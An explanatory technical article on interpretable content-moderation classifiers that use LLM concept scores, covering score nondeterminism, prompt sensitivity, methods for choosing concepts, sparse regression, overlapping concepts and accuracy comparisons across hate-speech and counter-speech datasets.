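A model's total score can stay almost the same between runs even when many of its individual answers change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked a range of models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 1, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B Instruct had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across repetitions, but the model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on just half of the questions. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raised that share to 79%. The much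 larger Llama 3.3 70B reached 94% even at a temperature of 1.

Gains and losses on different questions had cancelled out in the total. A steady total doesn't help the person whose comment a moderation system removes, so a developer has to measure repeatability by scoring the same comments twice and counting how many verdicts change.

### Rounding and batch size

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues describe their scoring as deterministic, which it would be in exact arithmetic, since the same model and prompt always imply the same probability. But computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

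A computer that keeps three significant digits can get different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4, depending on the order. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and rounding removes the other 4 in the same way, so the result is 1,000. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

Language models often run at about 16-bit precision. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, stores 1.00012 as 1.0. With 32 bits, the error is less than one ten-millionth.

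Rounding makes results vary only if the computer adds the same numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the operations a language model uses to produce text give exactly the same result when a program repeats them on the same data. It therefore mostly rejects the popular explanation that the order of addition changes because the many parts of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order.

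The main cause is batch size. A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A comment's score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

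The fix slows the model down. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang. These tests timed text generation, so the slowdown could differ for concept scoring, which stops after reading the prompt.

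The texts that produced 80 versions of one answer were each 1,000 tokens long, and their first 102 tokens were identical. At the next token, 992 texts placed Feynman's birth in "Queens" and eight in "New York City", and each difference then changed everything that followed. A concept score uses only the first token of a reply, so differences cannot build up in this way.

A developer who runs an open-weight teacher privately may not need the special routines, because the computation should repeat exactly on the same machine with the same software and the same texts in the same batches. Customers of a commercial service can't control these conditions. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that fixing a seed usually can't remove differences caused by the provider's batching, numerical routines or choice of model version.

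### Why soft scores move and hard answers flip

Two runs can produce the same word from slightly different probabilities. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these differences by running the same prompts 50 times alongside varying numbers of other prompts and recording the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. For about 90% of these tokens, the highest and lowest values across the runs were less than 0.01% apart. The gap reached 5% for only about 1% of them.

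Those averages understate the variation in mid-range probabilities, because most of the top ten tokens have probabilities close to 0, which vary little. The variation was concentrated roughly between 0.2 and 0.8, where the teacher's least certain concept scores fall. It grew with batch size, but was similar for all the models, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and for both Nvidia and Huawei processors. Every test used a single processor, and results may vary more when a model runs on several.

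Fu and colleagues found that the raw scores behind the probabilities varied by similar amounts everywhere. The difference arises when the model turns raw scores into probabilities. If a concept score s compares only "yes" and "no", it is the sigmoid of the difference between their raw scores. When rounding shifts that difference by a small amount δ, the score changes by approximately

s(1 − s) × δ

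The table uses a shift of 0.1, chosen for illustration, and compares its effect with the noise from sampling one answer.

| Concept score | Change after a raw-score shift of 0.1 | Standard deviation of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Even a shift of this size changes the result far less than sampling does. In the worked example, the total would fall from 0.73 to 0.67 if all three raw-score differences moved by 0.1 in the direction that lowers it. The probability of "offensive" would drop by about one percentage point, and the classifier would still flag the comment.

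Developers who give the classifier the log-odds of each score, which helps with an overconfident teacher, lose the protection at the ends of the range. The log-odds move by the full 0.1 whether the score is 0.5 or 0.99. That is still small compared with the distance of 4.6 between those two scores on the log-odds scale.

A small disturbance can change a model's answer while changing the underlying probabilities only slightly. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question twice under greedy decoding. At one point in the first answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, so the model chose "know". In the second answer, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose "have". The probability of "know" fell by only 0.03 between the two runs.

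Suppose the concept "insulting" has a weight of 2, and rounding moves its score from 0.51 to 0.49. The soft score lowers the total by 0.04. The hard answer changes from 1 to 0 and lowers the total by 2, which is enough to reverse most verdicts in the worked example.

Soft scores can't prevent every reversal. The classifier still has to label each comment "offensive" or "not offensive", and a comment with a total of 0.01 could get either label. But only comments near this one threshold are at risk. With hard answers, every concept adds another threshold, and SCBM has more than 200 concepts. A developer can reduce the remaining risk by having a person review comments with a probability close to 0.5.

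### Models that reason before they answer

Reading probabilities from a reasoning model leaves much of the randomness in place, because the probability of "yes" depends on the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model samples before it answers.

Call q the probability of "yes" after a particular chain. The model's overall probability p is the average of q over all the chains it might write. The variance of a sampled answer then has two parts:

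p(1 − p) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) is the variance from the choice of chain, and E[q(1 − q)] is the variance from sampling the final word. Reading the probability after one chain removes only the second term.

Suppose 82% of a model's chains about the comment lead to a q of 0.99 for "insulting", and the other 18% lead to 0.01. The overall probability is 0.81 and the variance of a sampled answer is 0.152. The choice of chain accounts for 0.142 of this variance, so reading the final probability removes only about 7% of it. The final probability also makes the model look more certain than it is, because a moderator would see either 0.99 or 0.01 instead of the overall 0.81.

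Wang and colleagues observed this narrowing in models that wrote a short explanation before grading a text. They rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the model's probability distribution over them. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's standard deviation fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. The researchers interpret this as the model losing its initial uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning. When the models scored texts and the researchers took the average grade, skipping the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. When the models had to pick the better of two texts without scoring them, explanations mostly helped.

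Setting the temperature to zero makes a chain of reasoning repeatable only if the arithmetic repeats exactly. A rounding difference early in a long chain can change one word and everything after it. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, compared with under 2 points for the two models that didn't reason at length. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Doing the arithmetic in 32 bits removed the variation on AIME and nearly all of it on the larger set.

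A developer can average q over several chains, but this again requires repeated sampling, and each chain may be hundreds or thousands of tokens long. Switching the reasoning off takes less compute, where the model allows it. Evidence from grading suggests that this may not hurt accuracy on a question as simple as whether a comment is insulting, although none of these studies tested concept questions.

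### Changes in wording

A score can be perfectly repeatable for one prompt and still change when someone rewords the prompt. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.90 between scores from two typical personas, and 0.59 to 0.63 between scores from prompts with and without definitions. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two sets of scores have in common, which is about 81% in the first case and only 35% to 40% in the second.

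Yet when the researchers added the definitions, macro-F1 hardly changed on GermEval, going from 0.781 to 0.778, and fell from 0.739 to 0.702 on a set of YouTube comments. The classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a weak test of whether its scores are stable. Unstable scores may not matter to someone who only wants the labels, but a moderator who reads the individual scores could see quite different explanations for the same comment. Rating scales cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues found that the best range of grades varied with the model and dataset.

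The wording also affects whether the first token reflects the model's verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked small open-weight models to choose the better of two responses and reply with one character. Three Qwen3 models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, even with reasoning mode switched off. A program that compares only the probabilities of the two permitted answers would still record a verdict for those pairs.

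To test the forced verdicts, the researchers swapped the order of the two responses. On the pairs where the models hadn't been ready to answer, the forced verdict changed 90% of the time, because it almost always favoured the response that came first. When the models could write a full reply, their verdicts changed 47% of the time. A forced reading can therefore be repeatable and still depend more on the prompt's layout than on its content.

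Simply labelling the two responses 1 and 2 instead of X and Y raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B started with a verdict from 51% to 68%. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that SCBM uses as its teacher, started with a verdict on nearly every pair. But Villuri and colleagues cite another study in which Llama 3.1 8B, given a different prompt, produced a valid first token only 9.5% of the time.

A concept question concerns one text, so the teacher can't favour a response because of its position. But the ratio P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) also gives a score when the teacher isn't about to answer, and that score may lean towards "yes" or "no". Checking that P(yes) + P(no) is close to 1 reveals these cases. The check misses cases where a model starts with one verdict and argues its way to the other, which happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where the first token looked like a verdict.

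Averaging the scores from several differently worded prompts would reduce the influence of any one wording, but it would take more teacher runs. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reduce that influence, because the wording affects the scores in the same way every time.

### Changes of model

A commercial provider can update or withdraw a model, and the new version may judge the same comments differently. An open-weight model stays the same unless the developer changes it, but developers can easily change it by accident. For instance, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues ran their teacher models in a compressed 8-bit form, so anyone who repeats their work with the uncompressed models should expect somewhat different scores.

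Their comparison of two teachers gives an idea of how much the model can matter. A logistic regression that separated two kinds of trolling reached a macro-F1 of 0.356 with scores from Llama 2 and 0.671 with scores from the later Llama 3.1. On the Reddit dataset with three labels, the improvement was smaller, from 0.504 to 0.577. In both comparisons, the researchers fitted a separate classifier to each teacher's scores.

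Replacing the teacher without refitting the classifier is riskier, and even a better teacher can make the results worse. In the earlier calibration example, the teacher gave 0.1 + 0.5s instead of the true score s, and the classifier corrected for this with a weight of 4 instead of 2 and an intercept 0.4 lower. If the developer switches to a teacher that gives exactly s, the concept's contribution for a comment with a true score of 0.8, including the intercept change, jumps from 1.6 to 2.8. The classifier will flag too many comments because it still corrects for an error that the new teacher doesn't make.

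To catch this, a developer can save a fixed set of comments with their scores and rescore them after every change to the model, prompt or hardware. If the scores differ by more than rounding error, the classifier needs refitting. The human labels for the final task remain valid, so refitting requires only new teacher scores.

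## Choosing the concepts and fitting the small classifier

In the example of the comment about the town, the three concepts and their weights were given. In practice, a developer has to choose the concepts and fit the weights. These tasks affect each other, because adding concepts improves predictions up to a point but also makes each weight harder to interpret.

### Lists written by experts

For SCBM, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues started with definitions and adjectives from published research on hate speech and counter speech (replies that push back against hate). Social scientists then helped them refine the list and extend it to more than 200 adjectives. It includes adjectives for attacks, such as "dehumanizing", and for constructive replies, such as "conciliatory".

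Such a list has the advantage that people who know the field chose every concept. But experts can overlook something that matters in a particular dataset, and they tend to include near-synonyms. The German list contains both "faktenbasiert" and "faktenbezogen", which mean roughly "fact-based" and "factual", and both "xenofeindlich" and "xenophob". Translation can also introduce errors. The published English list translates "objektiv" as "lens" (the camera part) instead of "objective".

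### Concepts from misclassified texts

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, had an LLM build the list of concepts from the classifier's mistakes. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts. In each round, a program looks for training texts that have similar concept scores but that the classifier gets wrong. If the only concepts for restaurant reviews are "atmosphere" and "food quality", a three-star review that praises both but complains about the short menu gets the same scores as a glowing five-star review. The program gives GPT-4 examples like these and the existing concepts, and GPT-4 might propose "menu variety".

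For the new concept, GPT-4 also writes a question, a fixed set of answers and a guide to choosing between them. Answers count as 1 if positive, −1 if negative and 0 if unclear or not applicable. The program then scores the texts and refits the classifier. It keeps the concept only if predictions on 100 random training texts improve by more than a set threshold. It stops after 30 rounds, so a list never has more than 30 concepts.

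An improvement on 100 texts can easily be luck, since a single text changes accuracy by one percentage point. The 100 texts may also include some that GPT-4 used to come up with the concept. When three of the researchers reviewed the concepts for six datasets, they judged only 1% irrelevant. But 25% repeated another concept, even though the prompt had listed the earlier ones, and 15% amounted to asking for the final label.

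An LLM can also use the classifier's errors to revise the concepts. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (Wang, 2026) did this for customer-service dialogues, scoring each concept from 0 to 4. The LLM could merge, remove, add or redefine concepts. One round of revision turned eight concepts into ten and reduced the classifier's loss on 30 development dialogues from 1.63 to 0.76. This revision used statistics as well as examples of errors. A revision using only the examples reached 0.72, so the statistics had no visible benefit.

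### Hundreds of questions, then pruning

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, generated a large set of questions and then discarded most of them. They wanted to predict brain activity in fMRI scans of three people listening to podcast stories. They gave GPT-4 six prompts, including one that asked for questions based on neuroscience and psychology research and another that contained sample sentences from the stories. This produced 674 yes-or-no questions, which smaller LLMs answered for ten-word stretches of text.

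To select questions, the researchers used a regression method called elastic net, which chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σ wⱼ²

The λ₁ penalty pushes the weights of less useful questions to exactly zero, and the λ₂ penalty discourages large weights. In one version, 29 questions remained. For one listener, predictions from these 29 questions had a correlation of 0.122 with the brain responses, compared with 0.118 for an older interpretable model with 985 inputs. All 674 questions reached about 0.14 for the same listener, so pruning lowered accuracy somewhat.

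The final list still has some duplicates, such as whether a sentence "mentions" a specific place and whether it "references" one, which have almost equal weights. The λ₂ penalty encourages splitting weight between duplicates. Two identical questions with weights of 1 each make the same predictions as one question with a weight of 2, but the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. The λ₁ penalty is the same in both cases.

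This approach takes a lot of computation at the start, because the teacher has to answer every question for every training text before the regression can discard any of the questions.

### A Bayesian search

*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) identifies two weaknesses of building a concept list from the classifier's mistakes. The LLM can read only a few misclassified examples at once, and a concept that enters the list early stays there. The paper's method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list and repeatedly tries to replace one concept at a time.

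Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, which says how plausible each possibility is before anyone looks at the data, and updates it to a posterior. Nobody can write down a prior over every question one might ask about a text, so BC-LLM relies on the LLM's sense of what is plausible. It works as follows:

1. The LLM writes short keyphrases for each text, such as "diabetes", and turns the most predictive ones into a first list of K questions.
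2. The program removes one question and selects a random half of the training texts. In this half, it looks for keyphrases that help predict the label when combined with the remaining questions.
3. The LLM uses these keyphrases to propose ten replacement questions, with a probability for each.
4. The LLM answers all ten questions for every text, using one call per text.
5. The program picks a candidate and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new list predicts the labels in the other half of the data.

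With a single candidate, the probability of accepting it is

min(1, P(held-out labels | new list) / P(held-out labels | old list))

where both probabilities also take into account what the first half of the data shows about the weights. A question that makes the held-out labels more probable always replaces the old one. A question that makes them half as probable still replaces it half the time, which allows the search to leave a mediocre list that no single replacement would improve.

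Splitting the data is a compromise. If the LLM had no information about the labels, most of its proposals would be irrelevant. If it used all of the data, the acceptance rule would rest on the assumption that every proposal already reflected the evidence, so it would accept them all, including the LLM's mistakes.

BC-LLM's search produces a collection of lists of questions, and the method averages their predictions. The share of lists that contain a question shows how strongly the data support it. In a study of which heart failure patients would return to hospital, 76% of the lists included a question about a history of drug use, but only 12% included one about whether the patient was stable at discharge.

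Feng and colleagues' main theoretical result is that, under certain regularity conditions, the search concentrates on the most predictive list of K concepts as the training data grow, even if the LLM's prior is poor. This result describes the search's long-run behaviour, but the experiments went through the list only five times. Which list is most predictive also depends on the teacher's answers, so if the teacher judges an important concept badly, the search may select a less relevant concept that the teacher judges well.

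To test whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, the researchers generated an artificial outcome for real hospital notes from five facts: whether the patient drank, smoked, used drugs, was unemployed or was retired. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five correct questions. It kept several versions of the smoking question because the data could not distinguish them. The researchers counted a question as correct if the teacher's answers to it correlated above 0.5 with its answers to the true question. This is a loose criterion, but they also checked the matches by hand.

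In the heart failure study, four clinicians rated how relevant each concept was, without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5 out of 3, and the other methods' concepts averaged 2.1 or less. Some concepts suggested things the hospital could do, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments.

BC-LLM's final lists are short, but the search still takes a lot of scoring. With four concepts, five passes and ten candidates each time, the teacher answers up to 200 questions about every training text, though it answers them ten at a time. SCBM has about the same number of adjectives.

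### Questions at several levels of detail

A short list of questions works well when the developer knows the task. General-purpose systems, which compare or search texts on any subject, need many more. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, tried to make such long lists readable.

One study grouped 6.8 million texts by similarity into 40 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster into five until there were four levels. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten questions meant to be answered "yes" for texts inside the cluster and "no" for texts outside it. A filter removed near-duplicates and kept the questions that separated the texts best. This left 213 questions at the top level and 861, 3,462 and 13,914 at the levels below.

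The researchers then linked each specific question to the more general question it most strongly implied. The system still compares texts using the specific questions, but it shows people the general ones so they have fewer to read. The third level offered the best balance, because the fourth added many questions and improved performance only slightly. With equal numbers of questions and high confidence required for a "yes", general questions did better because very specific ones nearly always got a "no".

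A text that fits a specific question doesn't always fit the general version of it. For example, the paper generalizes a question about "health or medical conditions" to one about "physical or anatomical concepts". An article about depression might fit the first but not the second. The researchers measured readability by counting the questions a person would have to check, not by testing whether people understood the results.

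### How much the choice of list matters

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tested SCBM's list of adjectives by training the model on random subsets of it, ranging from one adjective to the full list, with 100 subsets of each size. Performance on test data levelled off at around 100 adjectives, while performance on the training data kept rising. This suggests that the extra adjectives mostly helped the model fit chance patterns in the training set. Because the subsets were random, the result doesn't show how few well-chosen adjectives would be enough.

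They also asked GPT-4o to write a list. Over four rounds, it produced 321 different adjectives for distinguishing counter speech from other comments. These covered only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives, even when synonyms counted as matches. Yet the resulting classifier did almost as well:

| Dataset | Experts' list (macro-F1) | GPT-4o's list (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GermEval | 0.781 | 0.778 |
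| YouTube comments | 0.739 | 0.720 |

GPT-4o wrote its list of concepts for the YouTube task, but the list compared slightly better with the experts' list on the German comments than on the YouTube ones. This is encouraging for anyone who can't afford experts. Because two very different lists can reach high accuracy, high accuracy is little evidence that a list contains the right concepts.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an extreme case of this problem in image classifiers. Many of them start from a vector x that a large network computes for each image. They multiply x by one matrix to get concept scores and multiply those scores by another matrix to get the label. The whole calculation is

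label scores = W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

which is an ordinary linear classifier on x. If W₁ contains enough independent concepts, training can choose W₂ to produce almost any such classifier, whatever the concepts are called. When the researchers replaced relevant concepts with random strings, accuracy hardly changed.

An LLM's concept scores are not a fixed linear function of the text, so this argument doesn't apply directly to SCBM. But 200 scores may carry enough general information about a text to predict the label, even if some of the concept names are irrelevant. A developer can check by scoring the texts on irrelevant adjectives such as "wooden" or "triangular". If the classifier still does well, its accuracy doesn't depend on the meaning of the concepts.

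### Fitting a sparse logistic regression

Once the teacher has scored the training texts, fitting a logistic regression takes seconds on an ordinary computer. To keep the number of concepts small, a developer can add the same kind of penalty that pruned the brain-activity questions. Training then minimises

−Σᵢ log P(correct label of text i) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

A concept keeps a weight of zero as long as

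|Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) sᵢⱼ| < λ

Here yᵢ is 1 if people labelled text i offensive and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the classifier's current probability of "offensive", and sᵢⱼ is the text's score for concept j. So yᵢ − pᵢ is the error that remains after the classifier has used the other concepts, and a concept gets a nonzero weight only if its scores correlate strongly enough with those errors. "Derogatory" may predict offensiveness well by itself and still get a weight of zero, because "insulting" already accounts for the same comments.

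A larger λ removes more concepts. Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the classifier to most of the training data and testing it on the rest. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain, so developers often refit the classifier using only the selected concepts. Benara and colleagues did this with their 29 questions, using only a squared penalty.

The penalty can fall too heavily on concepts whose scores vary little. Suppose scores for "insulting" range from 0 to 1, but those for "dehumanizing" only from 0 to 0.1. "Dehumanizing" then needs a weight ten times as large to have the same influence, so its penalty is ten times as large too. Dividing each concept's scores by their standard deviation solves this. Each weight then shows the effect of a typical difference in score between texts, rather than of going from 0 to 1.

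### Reading a concept's contribution

In the worked example, each concept's contribution was its weight times its score, so "questioning" subtracted 0.15 from the total. This measures contributions from a starting point of zero, that is, from a comment that fits none of the concepts. A moderator may prefer to know why this comment was riskier than an average one. That contribution is

wⱼ × (score − average score)

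Suppose the average scores are 0.30 for "insulting", 0.40 for "generalising" and 0.35 for "questioning".

| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution from zero | Contribution relative to the average comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting | 2 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| Generalising | 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Questioning | −1 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

The average comment has a total of −0.85, and adding the last column to that gives the same 0.73 as before. But "questioning" now counts against the comment instead of in its favour, because the comment contains less questioning than average. Both explanations are correct, so a moderation tool has to make clear which one it displays.

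Weights also describe the classifier as a whole, and they can expose flaws in the data. One of Ludan and colleagues' tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their model used concepts that concerned only one of the sentences, which shouldn't be enough to answer the question. Earlier research had found accidental clues of this kind in the dataset.

With more than two labels, the classifier has a separate weight for each combination of concept and label, and only the differences between a concept's weights affect the predictions. If "sarcastic" has weights of 3, 2 and 1 for hate speech, counter speech and neutral comments, the predictions are the same as with weights of 1, 0 and −1. A positive weight for counter speech therefore doesn't necessarily mean that sarcasm makes this label more likely.

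### When concepts overlap

These readings are reliable only if the data determine each weight fairly precisely, which they often don't when two concepts have similar scores. Suppose a developer adds "derogatory" to the example, and its scores always match those for "insulting". Then only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. The following classifiers all give the comment about the town a total of 0.73, but their totals change by different amounts when a moderator lowers only "insulting" from 0.82 to 0.10.

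| Weight of "insulting" | Weight of "derogatory" | Total before | Total after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.73 | −2.87 |

In the middle row, the comment is still just above the threshold after the correction. In the last row, the negative weight seems to mean that derogatory comments are less offensive. The moderator can avoid the problem by correcting both scores, which lowers the total to −0.71 in every case.

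Real scores are rarely identical, but the problem begins well before that. In a linear regression with two standardised concepts that have a correlation of r, the uncertainty of each weight is larger than it would be for unrelated concepts by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

In linear regression, correlation between two concepts increases the standard error of each one's weight, by a factor of 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. The uncertainty is mostly about how to divide the weight between the two concepts. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the difference between the weights is 199 times that of their sum. Logistic regression behaves similarly.

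Sharma and Liu (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analysed the same effect for larger groups of similar inputs. The weights can vary greatly from one dataset to another and alternate between positive and negative, without reflecting any real difference between the inputs. Sharma and Liu found that a squared penalty (ridge regularisation) suppresses these patterns, but warned that the resulting weights still need careful interpretation.

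The squared penalty (ridge) helps when two concepts are highly correlated. If their correlation is 0.99 and the penalty is moderate, ridge might keep 95% of the sum of their weights but only 9% of the difference, so they end up with similar weights. An absolute-value penalty tends to keep one concept and drop the other, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. This gives a shorter list, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the missing concept doesn't matter.

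A developer can detect unstable weights by refitting the classifier on many random resamples of the training texts and checking how much each weight changes. If weight keeps shifting between "insulting" and "derogatory" from one resample to the next, merging them or reporting their joint contribution is better. BC-LLM's collection of lists serves a similar purpose, because a reader can easily recognise several versions of the smoking question as a group.

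Overlap also affects another common measure of importance, the drop in performance when one concept's scores are shuffled among the test texts. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues did this for each of SCBM's adjectives. The average change in macro-F1 was below 0.004, except for "insulting" on GermEval, where shuffling lowered macro-F1 by 0.037. The other adjectives may still matter, because when the scores for "degrading" are shuffled, those for "derogatory" still carry much of the same information. Shuffling a group of similar adjectives together would show how much the group matters.

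### SCBM's gate and penalty

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues wanted the classifier to focus on different adjectives for different texts, which a linear model can't do. They added what they call a relevance gate. If v is the list of a text's concept scores, the gated scores are

z = sigmoid(Wv) ⊙ v

W is a square table of learned weights, with a row and a column for each adjective, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. Each score is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that can depend on all the other scores.

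Suppose the list also contained "quoting", and the gate for "insulting" were sigmoid(3 × insulting − 6 × quoting). If a comment scores 0.82 for "insulting" and 0 for "quoting", the gate is 0.92 and the gated score is 0.76. If the "quoting" score is 1 instead, the gate falls to 0.03 and the gated score to 0.02. The classifier can therefore learn to give an insult less weight when it is quoted.

The gated scores then go through a hidden layer, which computes several weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. A final layer combines these into a probability for each label. The classifier has about 76,000 parameters, more than half of them in W. This is far fewer than the 278 million in XLM-RoBERTa, a standard text classifier, but a logistic regression for two labels would need only a few hundred.

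To make the explanations more distinct, the researchers also tried a penalty on adjectives that are active for several labels. Let cᵢⱼ be the average gated score of adjective i for texts with label j. The penalty is

L_CD = (1 / number of adjectives) × Σᵢ Σ_{k<j} cᵢⱼ cᵢₖ

and training minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus λ × L_CD. An adjective with averages of 0.6 and 0.5 for two labels adds 0.30 to the sum, whereas one with averages of 0.6 and 0.05 adds only 0.03.

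With the penalty, the classifier used fewer adjectives and shared fewer of them between labels, while average macro-F1 fell by about 0.01. However, the penalty also discourages the use of an adjective such as "hostile" that fits both hate speech and angry replies to it, even if that adjective helps separate both from neutral comments. Halving all the gated scores also reduces the penalty to a quarter, and the next layer can compensate by doubling its weights, so part of the reduction in the penalty may not reflect clearer explanations.

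### Is the gated classifier still readable?

The inputs are as readable as before. A moderator can still look at the score for "insulting", change it and see whether the verdict changes. But the effect now depends on the comment's other scores, so no single weight describes its influence, and nobody can work out the result with three multiplications.

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues explain a prediction by listing the adjectives with the highest gated scores. The list shows which adjectives passed through the gate, but not how the hidden layer used them. A high gated score can count for a label, count against it or have little effect. In the paper's Reddit examples, "exclusionary" is among the top ten adjectives for a hateful comment, a neutral one and a piece of counter speech. It can't count for all three labels in the way that a positive contribution in a logistic regression counts for "offensive".

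A more faithful way to explain a prediction is to change each concept score in turn, for example to its average, and report how the probability of the label changes. This works for any classifier, but when concepts interact, the separate changes don't add up to the whole prediction. The gated model is easier to inspect than a network that reads raw text, but harder than a linear model. Its macro-F1 was about 0.015 higher on average than that of a logistic regression using the same concept scores. For a moderation team that has to justify individual decisions, this gain is small compared with the loss of fixed weights.

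### Rules and trees

Decision trees can capture interactions between concepts, and small ones are easy to follow. A tree might first test whether "insulting" is above 0.6 and, if so, whether "quoting" is above 0.5. Each path through the tree is a rule in plain language, and a tree with three levels of tests has at most eight rules.

Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, argue that rule learning suits LLM-generated features because there are few of them. Word counts and the vectors inside language models have too many dimensions, and rules based on them are hard to understand. The researchers used the method to find action rules, which recommend changes that should improve an outcome, in this case the quality and citation counts of research articles. Such recommendations need more support than predictions do, because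 well-cited articles may share a feature that did nothing to attract the citations.

Wang used a decision tree to turn a regression into instructions for an LLM. The regression predicted which points a customer-service reply should emphasise, given the state of the conversation. Wang approximated it with a three-level tree and put the tree's seven paths into the LLM's prompt as written rules. The same LLM judged 29 of 30 dialogues successful with the rules and 28 with a basic prompt, a difference too small to show that the rules helped.

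Each split in a decision tree is a threshold on a concept score, so a change from 0.61 to 0.59 can send a comment down a different path and reverse the verdict. Hard answers cause a similar problem. Overlapping concepts also make trees unstable. If "insulting" and "derogatory" are almost equally useful, changing a few training texts can change which one appears at the top, and the rest of the tree may change too.

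## How accurate these classifiers are

Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues compared SCBM with more than twenty alternatives on five datasets. GermEval labels German tweets as offensive or not. The other four cover two kinds of trolling, seven types of counter speech (such as facts, humour and questions), Reddit comments (labelled as hateful, neutral or countering hate), and YouTube comments (labelled as counter speech or not).

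The researchers measured macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it assigns the label) and recall (the share of the label's true cases that it finds). Macro-F1 averages F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Human labels used | GermEval | Trolling | Reddit | Counter-speech types | YouTube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
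| Llama 3.1, asked directly | None | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.270 | 0.203 | 0.438 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | None | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.267 | 0.361 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| Logistic regression on word features | Thousands | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.413 | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.514 |
| GPT-4o with examples | Five | 0.854 | 0.651 | 0.390 | 0.763 | 0.642 | 0.660 |
| Logistic regression on Llama 3.1's concept scores | Thousands | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
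| SCBM on the same scores | Thousands | 0.781 | 0.693 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.739 | 0.685 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large | Thousands | 0.786 | 0.680 | 0.572 | 0.746 | 0.781 | 0.713 |

Random guessing averages 0.39, so Llama 3.1 was barely better than chance when the researchers asked it for the label. A classifier trained on the same model's concept scores and human labels did far better. But SCBM averaged 0.028 less than XLM-RoBERTa-large, an ordinary text classifier with about 560 million parameters that the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled texts.

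Most of that difference comes from the dataset with seven types of counter speech, where SCBM scored 0.116 lower than the fine-tuned model. On the other four datasets, SCBM averaged 0.699 and the fine-tuned model averaged 0.705. The gap may arise because adjectives are poorly suited to distinguishing types such as questions and jokes. When colleagues of the researchers rated the adjectives behind SCBM's predictions on this dataset, they called 62% relevant for replies that state facts and 25% relevant for questions.

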